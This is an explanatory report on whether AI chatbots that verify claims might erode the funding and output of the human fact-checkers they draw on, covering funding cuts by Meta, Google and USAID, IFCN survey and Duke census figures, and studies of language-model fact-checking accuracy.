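# Will AI verification erode the human fact-checking it learns from?

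## What is the worry about AI verification and fact-checkers?

Fact-checking means testing a public claim against evidence and publishing a verdict. Newsrooms and nonprofits around the world do this work, and many offer the results for free. A growing number of people now ask an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok whether a claim is true, and the chatbot's answer sometimes rests on a fact-checker's article. The worry is that chatbots and similar systems will draw money, readers or volunteers away from human fact-checkers, leaving later AI systems with less reliable material to work from.

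A small case from February 2026 illustrates most of the worry. On 13 February, a social media post claimed that Katie Hopkins, a British media personality, had "unleashed hell in the Commons today" by accusing Muslim MPs of political interference. The post included two pictures that appeared to show Hopkins speaking in the chamber, and users shared it more than 1,000 times. *Katie Hopkins didn’t confront Muslim MPs in the House of Commons*, an article by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, rated the claim false. Hopkins is not an MP, Hansard (the official record of Parliament) contains no such speech, and the Commons had risen for recess the day before. An image search also found a hidden watermark that Google's AI tools embed in the pictures they generate.

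At the time, the charity was running a trial in which its reporters put a neutrally worded question about a claim to several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing a fact-check, then asked again once it was out. On the Hopkins claim, Full Fact recorded a wrong answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models, before publication. Afterwards, Grok and one Gemini model gave the right answer and referred to the fact-check. Google objected that the trial used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and OpenAI objected that the set-up did not match what ordinary ChatGPT users see. Those objections matter for estimating how often the public meets such errors, but this correction still went from a newsroom to a web page to a chatbot's answer.

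Full Fact uses the same web page to ask readers to sign up for its newsletter, which includes occasional appeals for money, and to remind them that its checks are "free to read but not to produce". Someone who got the answer from Grok would see none of this without clicking through.

### What fact-checkers and note writers do

Fact-checkers follow a fairly settled routine. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) divides it into four steps: choosing a claim, collecting evidence, deciding on a verdict and writing the article. *How we fact check*, by the charity Full Fact, says its staff give priority to claims with the most potential to harm people, which often means claims that have spread widely or that a party's candidates keep repeating. They work out what the speaker meant, including any unstated assumption, and usually ask the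 speaker for a source. They aim for at least two sources on the central point and consult outside experts when their own knowledge isn't enough. A second researcher reviews every article before publication.

Some fact-checking is desk research, like the Hopkins check, where everything was already online for anyone who knew where to look. Other checks require fact-checkers to contact people. In the summer of 2026, social media users shared a Manchester City Council document as proof that officials had arranged offices for "Number 10 North", a Manchester branch of the prime minister's office, before Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, had won his seat in the Makerfield by-election that June. The document did not name the tenant. Full Fact asked the council and the Cabinet Office, and the council replied that the lease was for a different part of the building and a different public body. A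 web search would probably not have found that answer, because the council gave it in response to a question. In *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media*, Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025) say that checking a claim often means creating new knowledge by contacting experts or first-hand witnesses.

In this report, a fact-checking organisation is a newsroom or nonprofit whose staff produce fact-checks under published standards. The best-known standards come from the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which accredits fact-checkers in many countries. Under IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, independent assessors measure each applicant against 31 criteria. Applicants must treat equivalent claims alike whoever made them, give enough detail about sources for readers to repeat the work, and correct their mistakes openly. Independent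 organisations must also name every source that supplies 5% or more of their revenue. Organisations under the editorial control of a state, a party or a politician cannot join.

A crowd note is a short, sourced correction that platform users write and that appears under a post if enough raters approve it. The model for other crowd-note systems is Community Notes on the social network X, which displays a note once enough contributors "from different points of view" have rated it helpful. Meta has a similar system for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and its *Helpful Community Notes* describes the same condition, agreement among people who normally disagree. A note that meets this condition is called a helpful note. The writers are anonymous volunteers with no editor. A note usually answers one post, whereas a fact-check may deal with a broader claim that appears in many posts. Platforms have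 also begun to accept AI note writers, which are automated accounts that propose notes for human raters to judge.

These volunteers sometimes cite published fact-checks as evidence, so they depend on professional fact-checkers much as a chatbot might. They are also human checkers, and AI could displace them too.

### How a fact-check gets into an AI answer

AI verification means using a language model to judge whether a claim is true. It is most visible on X, where users ask a chatbot publicly under a post. DW's *Fact check* (2025) opens with the stock phrase, "Hey, @Grok, is this true?", and reports that thousands of X users have asked Grok to check information for them. AI verification can also happen without a request, as when an AI note writer picks out a post and drafts a correction. Fact-checkers use AI too, but often to find claims that a person then checks. According to Full Fact's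 *Frequently asked questions*, the charity's software monitors news, radio and social media for claims worth checking and for old falsehoods that are circulating again.

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how text continues. A fact-check can affect its answers through training or retrieval.

Before a model is released, training adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions fit the text that developers have collected. A model trained on a fact-check tends to answer along the same lines, but it does not normally keep the article as a document that it can look up or link to. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, an audit of how models handle fabrications from state influence operations, describes answers that echo the specific vocabulary of corrections published within the model's training period, which may be a trace of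 this learning. Training data ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff, so a model cannot have learned from it about a rumour that started later. For this reason, *RealFactBench* (2025), a test of language models on real-world claims, separates claims from before 2024 from claims after 2025.

In retrieval, the system searches the web when a user asks a question and gives the model the text of some pages. The model then writes an answer from them, often with links. The corrected Hopkins answers must have come from retrieval, since the article had only just appeared and developers do not retrain a released model every time a newsroom publishes.

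Publishers can partly separate the use of their pages for AI training from their use in AI search. OpenAI runs several crawlers, which are programs that fetch web pages. GPTBot collects pages that may go into training, OAI-SearchBot finds pages for ChatGPT's search answers, and ChatGPT-User opens a page when a user's question calls for it. A fact-checking site can admit OAI-SearchBot and refuse GPTBot, or the reverse. The separation is slightly incomplete because partner outlets republish some fact-checks on sites with their own crawler settings.

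A shortage of fact-checks would also affect retrieval sooner than training. If Full Fact had closed in January 2026, no chatbot could have retrieved its Hopkins article in February. The shortage would affect training when developers next built a model on text from that year, and they could still use the charity's older articles as long as somebody kept them online. The two routes also differ in the readers and income they bring publishers. A retrieved fact-check can appear as a link that sends some people to the publisher, while an answer that comes purely from training normally has no link.

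### The loop and where it could break

The media consultant Katya Gorchinskaya, in *Your AI butler will serve you “factslop”*, puts the fear in its starkest form, about news organisations in general. Users get what they want inside an AI system and never leave it. The organisations that produced the facts lose their traffic, and many collapse. The system still needs something to ingest, and the suppliers left standing are the ones with a stake in selling, persuading or lying. This is a forecast in an opinion essay, and Gorchinskaya offers it as one. Applied to fact-checking, it comes apart into four links:

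1. AI verification depends on human fact-checks.
2. The use of AI verification takes money, readers or volunteers from the people who make them.
3. Fewer or poorer fact-checks result.
4. Later AI systems get worse at telling true claims from false ones.

All four have to hold, and each could fail on its own.

AI systems' dependence on fact-checkers is easy to overstate, because a system can cite a check it didn't need. Grok referred to Full Fact on the Hopkins claim, but it might have reached the same verdict from Hansard and the parliamentary calendar. It is much harder to imagine a system reaching the same verdict on the Manchester lease from other sources. Measuring dependence requires finding out what the system would have answered in each case if nobody had published the check.

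Whether chatbots take readers from fact-checking sites similarly depends on what those readers would have done otherwise. A site loses a visit if someone who asks a chatbot about a rumour would have gone to the site instead, but not if they would have believed the rumour and scrolled on. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 fact-checkers for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* and report that they regard crowd notes and AI note writers as tools that can support their work but cannot replace it. A platform or donor looking for savings may take a different view of what the tools can do.

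A fact-checking organisation that loses income won't necessarily publish fewer checks, either. It could cut its training courses or campaigning first, find another funder, or use software to do more with fewer people. Fewer checks would hurt later AI systems only if those systems had no good substitute, and they might learn to work directly from official records and statistics. AI systems might also get worse for other reasons, such as model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose accuracy and variety.

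A person can find every step in this chain plausible and still doubt the conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four links has a 70% chance of holding if the ones before it hold. The chance that all four hold is then 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The links are also matters of degree. If dependence is weak and the loss of income is small, the final effect is very small.

The loop also requires people to keep using AI verification after it gets worse, a condition that people who describe the loop tend to leave out. If users noticed the decline and returned to human fact-checkers, the loop would correct itself. But it is doubtful that they would notice, since people usually ask a chatbot about a rumour because they don't know the answer.

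Fact-checking could also shrink for reasons unrelated to AI, as when Meta decided in January 2025 to stop paying fact-checkers in the United States. Borenstein and colleagues warn that political pressure and the loss of platform money will damage the quality of crowd notes, an argument that doesn't involve AI. Cuts to fact-checking may even lead people to use chatbots. The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) describes users turning to chatbots while platforms were cutting back on human fact-checkers. A rise in chatbot use alongside a decline in fact-checking therefore wouldn't show which caused the other. It would also be consistent with platforms causing a shortage of fact-checking that later makes AI verification worse.

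### Fewer organisations, fewer checks, less reliable knowledge

People who say fact-checking is in decline may mean that organisations are closing, that those still open are publishing less, or that the public finds it harder to learn what is true. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

The first two can at least be counted. Augenstein and colleagues cite 439 fact-checking projects in 111 countries as of May 2024. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), a study of how reliably language models check claims in several languages, gives a figure of about 110,000 fact-checks a year, taken from a 2021 source. Together, these figures imply roughly 250 checks a year per project, though they come from different years and output must vary widely between projects. The number of organisations is an imperfect measure of output, since two could merge and publish as much as before,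 or a large newsroom could halve its output and stay open. The number of checks is also an imperfect measure, because some checks are worth more than others. Augenstein and colleagues point out that payment by volume can push fact-checkers towards easier claims, so output could rise while difficult cases go unexamined.

The other two measures are meant as proxies for the reliability of public knowledge, which is the hardest of the three to observe. It concerns the information commons, the body of freely readable, reliable published knowledge that people and models both use, and whether true answers reach the people who need them. Reliability could improve even as the number of checks fell, if AI systems brought each remaining check to a much larger audience. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University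 of Washington, describes a chatbot finding and summarising the only existing debunk of some conspiracy theories, which was in Turkish. Few English speakers would have managed that with a search engine. If the Turkish publisher had closed a year earlier, the chatbot would have had no debunk to find, yet the world's count of organisations would have fallen by only one and the count of checks would barely have changed.

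## Who pays for fact-checking, and why has the money shrunk?

The English speakers who got the contents of that Turkish debunk from a chatbot almost certainly did not pay for it. Fact-checkers everywhere have this problem, because whoever checks a claim first bears nearly the whole cost, and anyone can then repeat the finding for next to nothing. Fact-checking organisations have therefore relied on sponsors, mainly technology companies, foundations and governments, and several of the largest sponsors cut back in 2025.

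### Why fact-checks are hard to sell

A fact-check is close to what economists call a public good, which one person can use without leaving less for others and which the producer can't easily withhold from people who don't pay. A publisher can put an article behind a paywall, but copyright protects its wording, not the facts in it. Full Fact had to spend staff time getting an answer about the Manchester lease that a rival website or a language model can pass on in one sentence.

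A project that publishes 250 checks a year on a budget of $400,000 spends $1,600 on each. No single reader would pay that to learn whether a rumour is true. If 200,000 people each got one cent's worth of benefit, the check would be worth $2,000, more than it costs. But nobody can collect a cent from each of them, least of all from people who don't yet suspect that the rumour is false.

A paywall would also keep out many of the people who most need fact-checks. In *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m* (Tobitt, 2026), Mark Frankel, Full Fact's head of public affairs, said that the most engaged people often see the charity's work anyway and that reaching everyone else is the biggest challenge. Almost all fact-checkers leave their work free to read.

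At GlobalFact, the annual fact-checkers' conference, in June 2026, Peter Erdelyi, a media executive from Budapest, said that fact-checking organisations have thought of themselves as public goods, which always struggle to find stable funding (Jacobson, 2026, *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*). Public and charitable money used to solve this problem, but Erdelyi thinks that is becoming less realistic. Of 20 organisations in Erdelyi's research, only two or three rely on donations alone, and two of those are developing paid products. Erdelyi suggested monitoring misinformation for insurers or writing guides for pharmacists. Such work might keep an organisation open, but a report that an insurer buys and keeps private adds nothing to the information commons.

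### Income, staff and coverage in 2025

The fullest account of fact-checkers' finances is the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025*. In February 2026 the network surveyed every organisation it accredits, and 141 of them (77.5%), in 71 countries, replied. Most are small. In 2025, 74.5% had a budget below $500,000, including 14.2% that ran on less than $20,000. The share with a million dollars or more rose from 11.3% to 17% in a year, while the share with between $500,001 and $999,999 halved from 17% to 8.5%.

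The network had asked many of the same questions a year before, for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2024*, and the two sets of answers look like this:

| Share of surveyed organisations that | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| reported lower revenue than the year before | 15.6% | 45.3% |
| cut full-time staff | 14.9% | 38.3% |
| added full-time staff | 42.6% | 23.4% |
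| had ten or fewer full-time employees | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| took part in Meta's programme | 61.4% | 56.2% |
| took part in TikTok's programme | 12.9% | 14.6% |
| named funding among their biggest challenges | 89.3% | 89.1% |

The last row shows that fact-checkers worried about funding as often in 2024 as in 2025, even though nearly half of them reported rising revenue in 2024. Their answers about revenue and staff are therefore a better guide than their stated worries, and those answers show that 2025 was a bad year. The survey may even understate the damage, because an organisation that closed in 2025 was unlikely to fill in a questionnaire the following February. Closures among small organisations might also help explain why the typical respondent had more staff in a year when cuts outnumbered hires, though so would a change in who replied.

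The network also asked organisations to rate their finances. Only 22.6% chose "sustainable", which meant having varied income, commitments over several years or enough reserves to get through a disruption. Another 67.2% called themselves vulnerable, and 8.8% said they were in crisis, with trouble meeting payroll, a large deficit or possible closure within six months. The question was new, so there are no earlier answers to show how much finances have worsened.

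Organisations also covered fewer topics, even though most reported larger audiences. The share that checked claims about climate science fell from 75.2% to 55.5%, historical claims from 59.9% to 40.1%, and public health from 95.6% to 86.1%. The 2024 report gives slightly different figures for that year, such as 92.1% for public health, but every named topic declined on either set of figures. The International Fact-Checking Network says it is unclear whether teams were doing less overall or deliberately narrowing their scope. These figures count any organisation that checked a topic at all, so a newsroom that went from fifty climate checks a year to two would not lower them.

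### Where the income comes from

On the network's published averages, grants made up 46.2% of revenue in 2025, up slightly from 45.3% in 2024. The share from Meta's programme fell from 45.5% to 34.3%, and TikTok's from 11.9% to 5.1%. But these averages have a flaw. The 2025 questionnaire required each organisation's percentages to add up to 100, so the averages across all 137 that answered should also add up to 100. They add up to about 128, and the 2024 averages to about 172. Most likely, each average leaves out at least some of the organisations that received nothing from that source, which makes every source look larger than it is.

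TikTok's 2024 figure of 11.9% of revenue shows how large the distortion can be. Only 12.9% of organisations took part in its programme that year. If 11.9% were the average across all respondents, TikTok would have had to provide more than 90% of the participants' income, even though most of them also worked for Meta.

The distortion was greater in 2024 than in 2025, so some of the apparent fall is probably an artefact. Organisations in Meta's programme also reported how much of their revenue came from it, in bands such as 26% to 50%, which allows a rough check. Taking the middle of each band gives an average of about 51% among participants in 2024 and 49% in 2025. Multiplying by the share of respondents in the programme gives about 31% of revenue across all respondents in 2024 and 28% in 2025. On this estimate, Meta's share fell by about three percentage points, compared with eleven in the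 published averages. Meta's funding may have fallen by more than its share did, since total revenue was also shrinking.

Some of the money counted as grants also comes from platforms, so a fact-checker could receive a grant from a nonprofit and still depend on a technology company. Just over half of the organisations received support from the International Fact-Checking Network in 2025, much of it through grant programmes. Google and YouTube have helped to fund those programmes. Tubefilter's *fact checking* page lists a $13.2 million grant from them to the network and its parent, the Poynter Institute.

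Reliance on a single funder is high, and measuring it avoids these averaging problems. In 2025, the largest source supplied at least three-quarters of all income for 34.3% of organisations, and between half and three-quarters for another 22.6%. Only 10.9% had no source that supplied more than 24%. More than half of accredited fact-checkers could therefore lose most of their income if one funder withdrew.

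### How many projects have closed

The Duke Reporters' Lab, a research centre at Duke University, counts fact-checking projects, including many that the network has not accredited. The lab's latest count, *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026), reports a peak of 464 projects in 2024. The number fell to 441 at the end of 2025 and 437 on 1 June 2026, about 6% below the peak. In 2025, ten projects opened and more than 30 stopped posting, the first time in the lab's records that closures had outnumbered openings three to one.

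Fact-checking projects open and close every year. The previous year's count, *2025 census* (Ryan, 2025), records 19 closures in 2023 and 13 in 2024, so perhaps half of the closures in 2025 would have happened in an ordinary year, and the rest need explaining. The longer trend is also better than that of the last two years. The field is still more than twice as large as it was at the end of 2016, when the lab counted about 180 projects. Its growth had already slowed by 2023, well before Meta's announcement.

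The lab revises its counts as it finds projects it had missed. In June 2025 it counted 451 projects active at the end of 2024, and a year later it raised that figure to 464. Small differences between counts published at different times therefore mean very little, but a net loss of 23 projects in one year, within a single edition of the census, is harder to dismiss.

Counts of articles are scarcer. Many publishers tag their fact-checks with code called ClaimReview so that search engines can recognise them. Ryan counted about 40,500 tagged articles in the first five months of 2024 and about 38,000 in the same months of 2025, a fall of 6%. This count is the closest thing to a direct measure of output, but only 60% of accredited organisations said they used the tag in 2024. That year also had many elections, which give fact-checkers more to do. The comparison ends in May 2025, before most of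 that year's staff cuts could have had their full effect.

### Meta's withdrawal

Meta launched its fact-checking programme in 2016, after accusations that Facebook had spread false information around that year's US presidential election. It pays outside organisations to rate posts, then labels the false ones and shows them to fewer people. By 2022 Meta said it had contributed more than $100 million to programmes supporting fact-checking, according to the Reuters Institute's *Amid war, vicious attacks and political turmoil, global fact-checkers fear the impact*. In early 2025 the programme included nearly 160 fact-checking projects, about a third of those active worldwide.

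On 7 January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on crowd notes there (Lacourt (2025), in *[US] Meta terminates its fact-checking programme*). He said this was because fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they created. Katie Sanders, editor-in-chief of the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, rejected this, writing in *Meta breaks up with fact-checkers. Here’s how it affects PolitiFact* (2025) that the censorious programme Meta described was not the one she knew.

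Many people outside Meta thought the motive was political. Donald Trump was about to return to the presidency, and Republicans had long accused fact-checkers of censorship. *The Art of the (Platform) Deal*, an academic article, interprets the decision as part of a strategy to win favour with right-wing politicians. Nobody outside Meta can confirm that motive, but it fits the timing better than a commercial one would.

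The best recent study suggests that Meta's fact-checking programme had an effect, so it doesn't support leaving on the grounds that the programme did nothing. A researcher from Sciences Po in Paris worked for 18 months inside the fact-checking unit of AFP, the French news agency, and collected data on 944 hoaxes. The research team compared those that AFP checked with similar ones that it left alone. According to Indicator's *An 18 month study found that fact checking on Facebook reduced engagement*, the programme can reduce the reach of false posts, partly through users' own behaviour. The comparison isn't perfect, since AFP left some claims alone because it couldn't find definitive evidence, and such claims may spread differently. The programme's opponents call this kind of reduction in reach censorship, so the finding would not have won them over.

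All ten partners in the American programme expected to lose their funding from it, according to Fox News' *Meta fact-checkers set to lose revenue, may shut down after Zuckerberg’s pivot*. Check Your Fact, a conservative fact-checking project, stopped updating in April 2025. Another conservative project, at The Dispatch, promised to continue, but its fact-check section has published only one new article since October 2025. Still, the number of American projects fell only from 65 to 61 over the year. Most of the world's net loss of projects was in countries where Meta's programme was still running.

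### The programme outside the United States

Indicator reported in January 2026 that Meta had renewed many contracts with partners outside the United States until the end of the year, but often for significantly less money than before. Such cuts are easy to miss because the programme still exists and the partners still count as participants.

On 9 September 2026 Meta began testing its crowd notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, and said it hoped they would end the need for paid fact-checking. During the test, the public would not see the notes and Meta's paid fact-checking programme would continue unchanged, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America*. Meta left out Brazil, its largest market in the region, and gave no date for the switch. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, responded within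 days. It urged Meta not to treat crowd notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, partly because the notes often rely on fact-checks themselves, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

Meta argues that notes do more than the fact-checkers did, saying it puts them on twice as many US posts a day as it labelled under the old programme. But they seem to be different posts. Reporters for Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (2026) looked for notes on the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 and found them on 3.0%. The equivalent figure for X was 20.5%. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York. Meta replied that its system is young and needs time. AFP's selection also reflects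 only one newsroom's view of what matters, but it is a reasonable test if Meta aims to replace that newsroom.

In Europe the programme has more money and more protection. A speaker at a 2025 journalism symposium said it was worth €20 million a year to European fact-checkers and that ending it would eliminate 250 jobs (ISOJ, *Panel Fact Checking in Journalism During Times of Platform enabled Mis Disinformation*, 2025). The speaker mentioned about 50 fact-checkers, which would mean an average of €400,000 each, but had an obvious interest in stressing how much was at stake. European Union law gives regulators some power to press platforms to keep such arrangements, and Meta describes its work with accredited fact-checkers there in its report under the EU's disinformation code. In August 2026, under EU pressure, Meta and TikTok agreed to fact-check false claims about the Spanish border at Ceuta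 after a surge in July that left nearly 100 people dead (Stanciuc, *Meta and TikTok agree to fact-check border content after Ceuta tragedy*, 2026).

### A worked example

A made-up organisation illustrates the effect these decisions can have. Of its $400,000 income, $200,000 comes from Meta, $160,000 from grants and $40,000 from donations and training courses. It spends $80,000 on rent, software and insurance, which it can't easily reduce. The other $320,000 pays eight staff $40,000 each, and together they produce 250 checks a year.

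Suppose first that Meta renews the contract at three-quarters of the old price. The organisation's income falls from $400,000 to $350,000, and it has to lose one employee and shorten another's hours. The share of its income from grants rises from 40% to 46%, although no foundation has given it more money. In the same way, the average share from grants could rise slightly in a year when grant money was shrinking.

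Now suppose Meta leaves altogether. Income halves to $200,000. Fixed costs still take $80,000, which leaves $120,000 for staff, enough for three of the original eight. If those three work at the same rate as before, they produce about 94 checks a year, so halving the organisation's income cuts its output by more than 60%.

Very little of this would appear in the usual statistics. The survey puts every budget between $100,001 and $500,000 in one band, so the organisation would stay in the same band. It would still be publishing, so the Duke count would still include it. Only the questions on revenue and staff, and a count of articles, would show the change. A real organisation would try to replace the money. None of the outlets the Reuters Institute interviewed after Meta's announcement said that losing Meta's money would force them to close.

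### Google, USAID and the newsrooms

Google withdrew with less publicity. In 2024, Full Fact received over £1 million of its £2.9 million income from Google or from funds that Google supports. In October 2025, Full Fact (2025) announced that all of this funding had ended and blamed a "perceived need to please the current US administration". The same announcement appealed for donations and gave no direct evidence of Google's reasons. The largest item that Tobitt lists, £443,482, had paid for the charity's AI fact-checking software, and smaller sums had supported research and election work. But Full Fact spread the loss across all its work, cutting 11 posts, about a quarter of its workforce. Frankel said in June 2026 that it was "probably producing fewer fact checks" than a year earlier. Meta, which gave Full Fact £353,475 in 2024, was still funding it.

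Google decided to stop funding AAP FactCheck in Australia as well as Full Fact, the University of Technology Sydney reported in July 2025 (UTS, 2025). Around the same time, Google stopped using ClaimReview tags to highlight fact-checks in its search results. A spokesperson called this a minor cleanup and said Google's tests had shown no effect on traffic to the pages, according to Poynter (2025). Fact-checkers had supplied the tags for free for ten years, and Clara Jiménez Cruz of the Spanish organisation Maldita complained that Google hadn't told them it was stopping. If Google's tests were right, the change cost fact-checkers little or nothing directly, but it may make future counts of articles less reliable because publishers now have less reason to add the tag.

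Government funding shrank too. The United States Agency for International Development (USAID) had supported journalism in many poorer countries until the second Trump administration froze its grants in early 2025 and then shut the agency down. The International Fact-Checking Network considers this the most notable of the year's other funding losses, with the worst effects in Eastern Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America. By April 2025, fact-checkers in Latin America were already reporting that many journalism grants had ended (Poynter, 2025). No source gives a total for USAID's funding of fact-checking, so it can't be compared with Meta's.

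Some organisations lost both Meta and USAID funding. Meta was the main source of income for the Mongolian Fact-Checking Center, whose founder, Dulamkhorloo Baatar, also runs a journalism centre that relied heavily on USAID. *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* (Francisco, 2026) describes how Baatar kept the outlet running by working with private companies and government bodies, including a campaign with the police against scams. That might be good public service, but the network's code forbids state editorial control, and a fact-checker that works with the police has to protect its independence when it checks claims about them.

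Some newsrooms have also stopped funding their own fact-checking. Glenn Kessler, who wrote the Fact Checker column at The Washington Post, took a buyout in July 2025, and the paper dropped the column after almost 20 years. Tegna, an American group of local television stations, closed its central fact-checking team in February 2025. TikTok's part in the decline is harder to judge, because its programme included slightly more organisations in 2025 than in 2024. The clearest case of lost platform funding is Logically Facts, an Irish-based organisation that, according to Ryan, stopped publishing in 2025 after losing its income from both Meta and TikTok.

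### Whether AI caused any of the cuts

None of these funders publicly gave AI as its reason for stopping. Meta cited bias and replaced fact-checkers with volunteers. Google said it was simplifying its search page. USAID's grants ended in sweeping cuts to American foreign aid. Funders could have undisclosed motives, and a company that sells AI answers may well feel less need to sponsor human fact-checking, but nobody has produced evidence that any of them stopped for that reason.

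Angie Drobnic Holan, the director of the International Fact-Checking Network, came closest to blaming AI for the loss of funding. Holan told the GlobalFact conference in June 2026 that fact-checkers had watched their business models erode, "undercut by AI-generated summaries and monopolistic platforms". This was one line in the speech, and Holan gave no figures to support it. Two months earlier, in remarks quoted by Francisco, Holan had attributed the funding problem to political pressure on technology companies in the United States and the sudden end of USAID's money, without mentioning AI.

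AFP explained its own troubles in 2025 similarly. Its head, Fabrice Fries, blamed US government cuts that had forced some clients to cancel their subscriptions, the loss of Meta's American contract, and the agency's failure to get big technology companies to pay for its work. Taipei Times (2025) mentions AI only as a pressure on the whole media industry, alongside falling advertising revenue.

AI would do most damage to income that depends on readers, and fact-checkers have never had much of that. Advertising and user donations each averaged less than 9% of revenue in 2024, even by an averaging method that overstates them. A fact-checker funded by a Meta contract and two grants could lose half of its website visitors without losing any money that year. Fact-checkers in commercial newsrooms are more exposed, because the parent company often depends on advertising and subscriptions, and a fact-checking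 desk is easy to cut. For-profit media outlets made up 34.8% of the organisations in the 2025 survey.

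## How much do AI answers depend on published fact-checks?

If fact-checkers publish less because they have less money, AI verification will get worse only to the extent that it depends on their work. The ideal experiment would ask the same system the same question twice, once with the fact-check on the web and once with every copy removed. Researchers have mostly tested parts of that comparison.

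### A test on PolitiFact's archive

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 language models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and 2024. PolitiFact rates claims on six levels: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false and "pants on fire" (false and ridiculous). The researchers gave each model the claim and its speaker, then asked for one of the six levels or "not enough information". They counted an answer as correct if it matched PolitiFact's rating. The main comparison covers 6,137 claims.

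Every model answered once without sources, and some also answered with their maker's web search switched on. In a further test, the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles. An older OpenAI model had summarised more than 24,000 of these, and for each claim a search program picked the three, six or nine summaries closest in meaning.

They scored the models by macro F1, which is more informative than the percentage of right answers when some labels are much more common than others. For each label, precision is how often the model was right when it used the label, and recall is how often it used the label when it should have. The label's F1 score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either figure is low. Macro F1 is the plain average of these scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

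Suppose eight out of ten claims are false and a model calls all ten false. It is right 80% of the time. For the label "false", its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.89. For the label "true", its F1 is 0 because it never identifies a true claim. Its macro F1, the average of the two, is therefore about 0.44. On DeVerna and colleagues' six-level test, picking labels at random would score about 0.16.

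These are the macro F1 scores for five of the models, with six summaries per claim where the researchers supplied them:

| Model | No sources | Web search | PolitiFact summaries | Search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | not tested | 0.89 | not tested |
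| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | not tested | 0.38 | not tested |

Without sources, the standard models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3, and the weakest did no better than random guessing. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, were only slightly better, and not consistently. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but did not help Gemini, which almost never gave a link. With the PolitiFact summaries, even the small and cheap GPT-4o mini did better than GPT-4o did with web search.

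DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are limited more by access to the right information than by poor reasoning about it. If so, AI verification depends heavily on whoever supplies that information.

### Which sources AI search cites

GPT-4o's gain from web search came with many links to fact-checkers. The search version gave at least one link in 64% of its answers. It linked to the PolitiFact article that checked the claim in 46% of all its answers, or about 72% of those with links. Fact-checking sites were the most common type of source, ahead of news and government sites, and FactCheck.org and Snopes were also among the most common sources. The 46% figure therefore understates how often the model had a fact-checker's work to draw on.

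A link to a fact-check doesn't prove that the answer depended on it, since GPT-4o also cited sites such as senate.gov that might sometimes have been enough to support the answer. In the 36% of answers without a link to a fact-check, the model may still have read one and not cited it.

In everyday use, fact-checkers probably matter much less. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed more than 366,000 links from about 24,000 of people's conversations with AI search systems in the spring of 2025. Only 9% of the links led to news sites. People were asking about technology, sport and other things that no fact-checker would look at. Most of a chatbot's answers would stay the same if it lost access to every fact-check. The dependence, whatever its size, is concentrated in the small share of questions about disputed claims.

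For those questions, the presence of a fact-check may improve the rest of the sources too. According to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, nearly 99% of the sources in DeVerna and colleagues' study had a good credibility rating. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal and colleagues (2026) put 100 claims on five misinformation-prone topics to four chat assistants and found that GPT-4o cited non-credible sources more often than the other assistants on sensitive topics. This result is less reassuring, possibly because every claim in DeVerna and colleagues' PolitiFact test had a professional fact-check available to find. But the two teams used different claims, so this is only a guess.

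### Looking up the answer

DeVerna and colleagues' test largely measures whether a model can look up an answer, so its high scores are weak evidence that models can judge claims themselves. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the top three in 96% of cases. A program that could recognise the matching summary and copy its last few words would have been right about 96% of the time without weighing any evidence. The best performer in the study, GPT-4o with both search and summaries, was right on 92% of claims. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, got only about four in ten right, even though it was usually given the answer.

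PolitiFact's labels were also the standard for correct answers, which gave an advantage to any system that had read PolitiFact. The line between "false" and "pants on fire" is PolitiFact's editorial judgement, which a system couldn't learn from official records. Even GPT-4o with search and summaries matched only 64% of PolitiFact's "pants on fire" labels. If PolitiFact got a claim wrong, a model would score higher by copying the mistake than by correcting it.

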